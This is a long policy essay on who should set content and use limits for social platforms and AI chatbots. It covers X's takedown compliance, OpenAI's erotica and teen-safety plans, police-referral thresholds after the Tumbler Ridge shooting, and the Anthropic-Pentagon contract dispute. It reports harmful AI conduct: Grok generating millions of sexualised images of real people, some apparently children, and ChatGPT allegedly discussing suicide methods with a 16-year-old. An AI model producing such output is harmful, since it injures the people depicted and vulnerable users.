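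Comparisons with other companies are no easier. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, cites Meta's reports for 2024, in which Instagram complied with 79 percent of Turkish removal requests and Facebook with 42 percent. X's figure for Turkey late that year was 86 percent. But the platforms count different things, even in the reports that Turkish law requires. *Türkiye — Law No. 5651 transparency reports* found that X's reports cover only complaints from individuals, while Meta's include those from courts and officials.

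X acts on more demands than Twitter did, certainly in Japan and probably in most places. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how many of those demands were lawful.

That last point is a serious problem for a legality standard, because an official's demand may misread the law or exceed it. Someone has to check, and Coda Story's *From Turkey to India, Twitter offers censorship on demand* reported that Musk had dismissed most of the people who did. X says it still reviews every request for legal sufficiency. But if it has too few staff for those reviews, it ends up deferring to whichever official sends the request, which neither voters nor legislators chose.

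X has sometimes resisted government orders. In 2024 it refused to obey a Brazilian judge's orders to block accounts, and gave in after the court shut the platform down across the country for more than a month. In India that year, it blocked posts about the farmers' protests but said publicly that it disagreed with the orders. It also sued over Sahyog, a government portal through which Indian officials send blocking demands, and lost in the Karnataka High Court in September 2025. A company can defer to a government while suing it or objecting publicly, but not while ignoring a court order and continuing to operate in the country, even if the order is a bad one.

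In August 2026, Musk announced that X users would be able to see which government had demanded a restriction and why. An Indian official replied that X would have to comply with Indian law, under which some blocking orders are confidential, according to The New Indian Express' *X will have to comply with Indian law* (2026). Such disclosure would do more to justify deferring to governments than complying with fewer of their demands would, since citizens cannot contest a restriction they do not know about. In most countries, Meta tells users which authority was responsible for a restriction, but it does not do so in India or Brazil.

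### How far the comparison with AI holds

A platform hosts what other people say, whereas an AI company's model, such as X's sister product Grok, produces the words or pictures itself. This strengthens the case for an interim line. When Facebook deletes a post, it silences someone who wanted to speak, which was Zuckerberg's and Musk's best argument for caution. When a chatbot declines to write something, the user can still write it. Refusals have drawbacks, especially for people who need information, but the company is limiting its own product rather than somebody else's speech. An AI company also has a weaker excuse for harmful output, because it trains and tests its model before anyone uses it. Facebook could say that it had not seen a post before a stranger published it.

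Government pressure on chatbots would be harder to see than pressure on social media. When a platform removes a post at a government's request, the person who wrote it may notice. If a developer agreed to stop its chatbot criticising a president, users would each read the changed answers alone, with no original to compare them with. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. A count of government requests to change what ChatGPT says would be more useful for judging deference to governments.

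Some lessons from social media apply to AI with little change. An AI company that writes its own definition of a harmful answer can meet a cap on harmful answers by narrowing the definition, just as a platform could with hate speech. A developer that follows local law everywhere will need people who can distinguish what the law requires from what an official merely wants. Legislators who ask companies to assess their own systemic risks, as the EU has done for platforms and since then for AI models, should expect the companies to set their own thresholds.

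The platforms' experience is a poor guide to regulating dangerous capabilities. Governments had good reasons not to define harmful opinions, but those reasons hardly apply to instructions for making a virus. No constitution protects a right to sell a product that helps people build biological weapons, so a legislature can set that limit when a company asks it to.

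## Content rules for chatbots

Sexually explicit stories are far less dangerous than instructions for making a virus. In most democracies, adults may read them, bookshops sell them, and the person who asks a chatbot for one bears most of the risk. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for age-verified adults starting that December. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He wanted OpenAI to draw boundaries as society does elsewhere, citing R-rated films as an example.

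The US film industry, rather than any elected body, decides which films get an R and enforces the rating. The Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, has run the ratings since 1968, partly to keep government censors away. A board of parents chooses each film's rating, and cinemas turn away unaccompanied children under 17 from R-rated films, although no federal law requires them to.

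### Who decided about erotica

OpenAI also made all four decisions. It named the category by separating erotica from content that harms other people, which it would still refuse. It chose how explicit ChatGPT could be and how sure the company had to be of a user's age. Its software estimated users' ages, and its executives decided whether to launch.

OpenAI delayed the launch of its erotic version of ChatGPT to early 2026 and then shelved it in March with no new date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Financial Times. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Altman had told Senator Hirono in 2023 that OpenAI could not reliably separate harmless adult content from the rest, and it seems it still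 could not. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, some employees doubted that the work served OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought the profit was too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation.

None of these people had been elected either. Legislators had some indirect influence, because several American states require age checks for adult material and OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. But no legislature had told OpenAI to refuse or allow erotica. The long public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June does not mention the subject.

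Altman was saying that adults should decide for themselves, and he never suggested that Congress should decide. Yet in August 2025 he had told an interviewer that he was proud OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, which would have raised revenue at the expense of users' long-term interests. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* treats the October announcement as a reversal, which is a little unfair because a flirtatious cartoon built to hold someone's attention is different from a story the user asked for. Still, in rejecting the avatar he had made a moral judgment about a lawful product. OpenAI made another when it shelved the plan, saying it would first research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

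The plan had not been revived by September 2026. That month, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, reported that the plan had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied.

### Grok and pictures of real people

xAI came closer to leaving the matter to the law. In late December 2025, people on X found that they could reply to a photograph of a real woman and have Grok post a version of it with her in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group could not tell from the pictures how many of the people in them had consented.

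Musk first held users responsible. On 3 January 2026 he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he wrote that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state. He had earlier proposed this legality standard for other people's posts on Twitter, and now applied it to pictures made by his own company's product.

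On 9 January, X allowed only paying subscribers to use Grok's image tool in replies. This reduced the number of people who could use it there but did not restrict the images they could make. On 14 January, X said Grok would no longer let any user edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It also said it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where they are illegal.

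The ban on edits was stricter than some of the relevant laws. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but it covers nudity and sexual acts, so it doesn't apply to a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. X had therefore stopped using legality as its standard for these edits and set its own rule, which it could have done before it released the tool.

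Regulators moved quickly, though only after the pictures had spread. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The British Parliament had already passed a law making it an offence to create intimate images of adults without consent, but ministers had not brought it into force. A company that obeyed only the law in force could ignore this offence, even though elected legislators had made their view clear by passing it.

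The argument for letting adults choose also fails for synthetic intimate images, because the person shown is not the user and has not consented. OpenAI's agenda supports making it a crime to distribute such images without consent. This request is clear, but it targets the people who spread the images and says less about what the maker of an image tool must refuse. For sexual images of children, the agenda goes further and says companies should build in detection and refusal.

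### Checking users' ages

Altman's promise about erotica depended on knowing who was an adult. OpenAI planned to estimate ages with software instead of asking everyone for identification, and The Next Web reported an error rate of about 10 percent in internal tests.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18, and its software misclassifies 10 percent of each group. It treats 10 children as adults and 90 adults as children. A stricter setting might treat only 2 children as adults but misclassify 300 adults, who would then have to show identification or be treated as children. The stricter setting catches 8 more children but misclassifies 210 more adults, or about 26 adults for each child. Engineering can't settle how many adults should have to show identification to protect one child, so a legislature has a good claim to set this threshold.

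OpenAI's agenda asks for "privacy-preserving age assurance", meaning ways to tell whether a user is a minor without collecting more personal data than necessary, but does not propose an error rate. Most of its other requests on young people resemble what ChatGPT already does. OpenAI launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026 and said it would try to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). The right-hand column of the table comes mainly from *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026).

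| What OpenAI wants the law to require | What ChatGPT does for users it identifies as 13 to 17 |
|---|---|
| Age assurance | Moves them to the teen version by default |
| Protection from harmful or unsuitable content | Limits material on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sex |
| Safeguards against manipulative interactions | May not suggest that it has feelings for the user |
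| Parental controls | Lets parents block access at set hours |
| Notifying parents when appropriate | Alerts parents with linked accounts in a few high-risk situations |

OpenAI has set an interim limit here and has said what sort of rule it favours. A law copied from its agenda would require little change from OpenAI but could require much more from a rival without these features. That alone does not make the request an attempt at regulatory capture, since a parent with no stake in OpenAI might want the same law. In the agenda, OpenAI also asks for independent audits and government enforcement, which would require it to show that its safeguards work.

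There is some reason to think that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens don't work well. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested the product, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that guardrails OpenAI had described were not working as promised. Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children and AI in January 2026, so the group is not a habitual opponent of the company. A law that listed required features would count a product like this as compliant. A better law would have to limit how often the safeguards may fail, and OpenAI has not offered a number for that either.

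Elgan draws a harsher conclusion from the launch, arguing that OpenAI has admitted it knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to for adults. A company that enforces a limit in one product does have to explain why it leaves the limit out of another. The explanation is easy for explicit stories, because adults are entitled to read them. It is harder to see what an adult loses if a chatbot is not allowed to hint that it loves them, although Altman would say that some adults want a companion that talks that way.

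### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse connected with violence, but had not told the police.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees looked at it and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Edelson has sued OpenAI over another death, so it has an interest in how people read these events. OpenAI confirms the ban and the review. It said at the time that it referred users to the police only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious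 physical harm to others".

This threshold is similar to the one the Supreme Court of Canada set in *Smith v. Jones* (1999) for lawyers who want to break a client's confidence to protect public safety. There must be a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the harm must be death or serious injury, and the danger must be imminent. But a worried lawyer can ask the client more questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only the messages the user chose to type.

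O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts more flexible, so a user might now meet them without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the killer's first account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public.

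O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, and might have found this one in time. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked Altman in March to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

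A looser threshold harms people too, as experts warned in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. If a chatbot has 10 million users and 10 of them are planning an attack, a strict threshold might catch 5 and wrongly report one in every 100,000 other users, or about 100 people. A looser one might catch 8 and wrongly report one in 10,000, or about 1,000. The company would find 3 more attackers by sending the police to some 900 more people who had written a violent story or had a bad night. Some of the people who most need to talk to somebody might stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew this. As with age checks, a legislature has a good claim to make this choice.

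Canada's ministers at first told OpenAI to find a better threshold without saying where it should be. They summoned its safety staff to Ottawa and told the company to change its protocols. If it did not do so very quickly, Justice Minister Sean Fraser told reporters, "the government's going to be making changes", as quoted by The Logic. In response, OpenAI promised direct contacts for the Canadian police and regular reviews of its detection thresholds. O'Leary offered to work with the ministers on the criteria, but she did not say what the law should require either.

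The government then introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. As published by the Parliament of Canada, the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a service "should" notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury, a much wider category than imminent and credible danger. Chatbot companies would have to report their own criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how often they had done so. Parliament would therefore name the category and the commission would recommend a threshold, but the company would still decide in each case whether to notify the police.

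A recommendation may be sensible for a judgment this difficult, and companies would find it awkward to ignore. But it leaves much of the substance for later, as the bill does generally. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), a law professor's commentary, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. In early December, ten months after the shooting, OpenAI's own criteria still applied. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

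British Columbia wanted more, and sued OpenAI in California in September for failing to notify the police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The company is entitled to test the order in court, but legislators choosing a threshold need to know how the old one failed, and O'Leary had promised to work with Canadian governments on that.

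### Lawful content and laws written for people

There is a good case for Altman's position on adult content. An adult who asks for an explicit story harms nobody else by reading it, and can judge better than OpenAI whether it is worth reading. Refusals also affect novelists, people with questions about sex that they would not ask a doctor, and people whose tastes a company's investors find embarrassing. If every frontier developer refuses, these users have few alternatives. A company that says it is not the moral police is at least declining a power nobody gave it. If voters think some of this material is too harmful to allow, their representatives can ban it in public, and courts can check whether the ban goes too far.

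This argument depends on legislators and judges having considered the harm in question. They wrote the rules on explicit material with books, films and photographs in mind, which are the same for everyone and finished before anybody sees them. A chatbot's effect on someone may come from months of conversation in which no single message is objectionable. 404 Media reported that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, responded to Altman's plan by saying that AI romance worried her more than AI erotica because it could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. "I missed you today" is not obscene, and nobody would want to forbid a person to write it, so a company that follows only the law would have no reason to stop a chatbot from writing it every morning to someone who has stopped seeing friends.

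In a counselling business's survey of 1,012 American adults, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, nearly a third said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The survey does not show how many of them came to harm. It remains unclear how common such harm is, so OpenAI's decision to study emotional attachment before launching erotica was sensible.

Another legal gap concerns the advice chatbots give to people in crisis. California makes it a felony for any person to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. But a chatbot is not a person, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that its developer deliberately encouraged a user nobody at the company had heard of. British Columbia's attorney general seems to see a similar gap in Canada. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she asked the federal government to change the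 Criminal Code so that somebody would be accountable for AI. If the law does not cover such advice, that does not mean legislators considered it and decided to allow it.

The law offers some recourse, since bereaved families can sue. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. Courts may use cases like theirs to decide what care a developer owes its users. But those rulings will come years after the conversations, and a company that waits for them has no limit to follow in the meantime.

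Legislators can also write rules specifically for chatbots. Under Bill C-34, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to die or to hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot uses "manipulative engagement techniques" to build an attachment that may draw the user away from other people or from reality. The first duty is precise enough for an engineer to implement. For the second, companies will have to decide when charm becomes manipulation unless the commission does.

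The bill would require age checks for pornographic content, but it defines such content as visual, so the checks would not apply to a written story. If Parliament passes that definition unchanged, the bill will not settle the matter Altman raised in October 2025. OpenAI will still have to decide for itself whether ChatGPT writes erotica for Canadians and how sure it must be that they are adults.

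## Military use and the phrase "all lawful purposes"

Under Bill C-34, Parliament and a commission would write the rules and companies would follow them. Those roles are much less separate when a military buys a chatbot. Congress passes the statutes, but the Pentagon writes many of the detailed rules on weapons and intelligence. Its lawyers also usually decide whether a particular use is lawful, and its officers are the customers.

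A developer that agrees to "all lawful purposes" is therefore formally deferring to Congress, but in practice it largely defers to its own customer. This would be a problem even with a fair-minded government, because any customer has a reason to interpret the rules in its own favour. In 2026 Anthropic refused to accept the phrase without two exceptions, and OpenAI accepted it with some added conditions.

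### How the dispute unfolded

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

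That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that the government needed it.

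Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

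### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines and includes the clauses that the company said would protect them. The table compares the original clauses with Anthropic's position.

| OpenAI's red line | OpenAI's contract, 28 February | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law and directives | No mass surveillance of Americans, whatever the law allows |
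| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No lethal autonomous warfare, whatever the law allows |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model may not take over decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval | No exception |

The weapons clause prohibits very little by itself, because it applies only where some other rule requires human control. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

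OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the government cannot loosen the contract's limits by changing those laws or policies. The published wording supports this for the rules on testing weapons, which it ties to the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023, but the wording on human control has no date. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. In June, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, Liang reports.

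OpenAI also relies on engineering. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. A drone that has to work without a connection therefore could not use them, though a weapon with a reliable connection perhaps could. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters, which it can update, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government.

These arrangements give OpenAI some control that Anthropic lacked. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and could not change a deployed model or shut it down. Its two exceptions were promises in a contract, so Anthropic set the threshold but left the Pentagon to judge whether each use crossed it. OpenAI left most of the threshold to law and Pentagon policy, but kept a role in judging uses and the power to block requests. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other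 suppliers would never hold a "veto power" over the Pentagon, yet OpenAI's filters seem closer to a veto than anything Anthropic had. Outsiders cannot check how the filters work on classified systems, so this comparison depends on OpenAI's description.

### Surveillance with data anyone can buy

Government agencies may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from data brokers, companies that collect and sell it. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* gives phone locations, web browsing and personal finances as examples. A broker's records of one person's movements may reveal little until they are analyzed, which until recently took a person's time.

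Suppose a broker sells a year of location records for 10 million phones, and an analyst needs an hour to work out where one phone's owner sleeps, works and worships. Doing this for every phone would take 10 million hours, or about 5,000 analysts working for a year. If a model can do it for 10 cents a phone, the whole job costs $1 million. The government could then afford to keep a file on every owner, using the same data under the same law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that AI could also use public information to unmask people who post anonymously.

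Anthropic and OpenAI both say they oppose mass domestic surveillance, and most people would probably describe those 10 million files that way. But a contract that allows every lawful use would permit them, so Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk. The Pentagon refused, according to Axios. OpenAI's original clause had the same gap because it covered only "private information".

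After widespread criticism, Altman asked Michael to rework the contract, and on 2 March OpenAI published new wording that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. Altman told his staff that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop*.

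The new wording is an improvement because it names the lawful practice that worried people. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow some monitoring of Americans. An analyst might search a purchased database for foreigners and collect data on thousands of Americans in the process, and the Pentagon could argue that it had not deliberately monitored them.

The Pentagon had now accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it had just refused from Anthropic. An official told Axios that this showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". That may be right, and Michael's email of 4 March also suggests that the two sides were not far apart on the wording. But if so, it is harder to see why Anthropic's limits made the company a danger to national security.

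### "I don't think this is up to me to decide"

Altman also took public questions about the contract. In Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, he said surveillance of foreigners had been the hardest part to reconcile. He had accepted that the American military would do some of it, but he still didn't like it. He said he respected the democratic process and added, "I don't think this is up to me to decide."

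There is a fair case for this. Congress has legislated on foreign intelligence for decades, so Altman was pointing to a question that lawmakers had already considered. He also admitted that he disliked the result, which suggests he was deferring to them rather than merely agreeing.

But the people this surveillance affects are foreigners, who have no vote on it. And Altman did have to decide whether OpenAI would sell its models for it. He said OpenAI had turned down earlier classified work that Anthropic accepted, so he knew the company could refuse.

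According to Fox Business, Altman said OpenAI had succeeded where Anthropic failed because Anthropic wanted the contract to spell out particular bans, while OpenAI was content to refer to existing law. Citing the law is more deferential only if someone other than the customer can say what the law means. Altman answered "Yes, I am" when asked whether he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what was legal.

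### Who should limit the military

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Altman makes the same democratic argument when he says that OpenAI is not the moral police. The argument is strongest in war, because an elected president commands the military and soldiers' lives may depend on whether a system works when they need it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that keeps doing business with the military but "reserves control over lawful military uses".

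The Pentagon had two incidents in mind. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, the Pentagon had good reason to reject any arrangement that required an officer to call Anthropic in the middle of an operation.

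A written exception is different because both sides know about it before anyone relies on the product. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth said there were many other suppliers. The public would have a stronger claim to overrule a refusal that all frontier developers shared, but one company's refusal only meant that the Pentagon had to buy from another supplier, which it did.

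Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. On weapons, it said that Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. This is partly an engineering question, so the developer's view deserves consideration, as a manufacturer's does when it warns that a helicopter cannot fly in ice. But engineers should not decide how many mistakes the military tolerates. Anthropic's claim would be easier to test, and to overrule when the technology improves, if the company stated the error rate at which it would drop its objection.

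Anthropic's case for its surveillance exception was that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", as Amodei told the Pentagon in an email quoted by the district court. The bulk-data example supports this. But Anthropic has no better claim than anyone else to say what a modern surveillance law should allow, so its exception makes most sense as an interim limit. If Congress did authorise the 10 million files after an open debate, Anthropic could still decline to help make them, but it could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up.

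EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) supports Anthropic's right to refuse but argues that Congress "has abdicated its responsibility" to protect privacy and has left Americans dependent on "the whims of private companies". OpenAI's contract, for example, gained a ban on using purchased data because customers and commentators complained over a weekend, and the parties could remove it just as quickly. Americans who object to a later version could not vote against it and might not know about it.

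### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The San Francisco case challenged the designation under a 2010 procurement law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. The Washington case challenged the designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law, because Congress assigned challenges under that law to the federal appeals court there.

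| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended the designation under the 2010 law and both wider bans |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled the designation under the 2010 law and the wider bans unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

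In March, Judge Lin found no legitimate basis for inferring that Anthropic might become a saboteur. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her rejecting the idea that the government could brand a company a potential adversary "for expressing disagreement". Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

In April, the appeals court in Washington left the designation in place for the time being, without ruling on whether it was legal (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's suppliers during a war. It also agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, and it sped up the case.

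In August, Lin issued her court's final ruling. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Much of her evidence came from a four-page memorandum in which Michael justified the designation. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found it significant that officials had kept negotiating with a company they called a threat. But, as EFF points out, she did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology count as protected speech.

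The appeals court interpreted the same events differently in September. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating regulation. Michael's memorandum contains some support for both interpretations. The court also applied a broader statute, the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but it shaped how each new version would behave, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

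This reading of "manipulate" is very wide. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI retains full discretion over filters that can block requests. By the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could probably designate OpenAI too if the two had a dispute over a filter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked.

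Her warning matters for judging deference as well as for procurement law. A company's agreement is informative partly because the company is able to refuse. If refusing can cost it billions of dollars, outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted "all lawful purposes" out of respect for elected government or fear of a large customer.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. None of the rulings settles whether the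 military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

### Bills to put the limits into law

Several members of Congress have tried to settle the question through legislation. On 17 March Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans, launch nuclear weapons, or kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. "Congress is behind", she said in a statement (Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, 2026). Other senators introduced similar bills in the following months.

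The most likely route is the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would forbid AI to decide on the launch of a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific. For example, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. Unlike Anthropic's contract, it would not ban autonomous weapons. The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own directive, so the Pentagon, as the customer, would write the rule. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had passed only in committee.

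The bills do less about surveillance. Liang reports that the Senate committee's text has less specific protections for Americans than the other Democratic proposals did. According to MeriTalk, one of those proposals would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to acquire personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections". Buying location records from a broker does not currently violate those protections, so the ban would not cover the practice that Anthropic had wanted to exclude. Legislators could cover it by borrowing the sentence about commercially acquired data that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI in March.

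## Who sets the threshold for dangerous capabilities

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities related to biological weapons before legislators did. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. So when executives ask governments to decide how much danger is acceptable, their own staff have usually written part of an answer.

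### Anthropic's limits on biological weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July contains a table of dangerous capabilities. For each capability, Anthropic gives a threshold, its own plan, and a recommendation for all frontier developers. Two rows cover chemical and biological weapons.

The lower threshold is for weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025, which it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous material, and security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic recommends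 that every developer make a "strong argument" that neither its product nor a theft of its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

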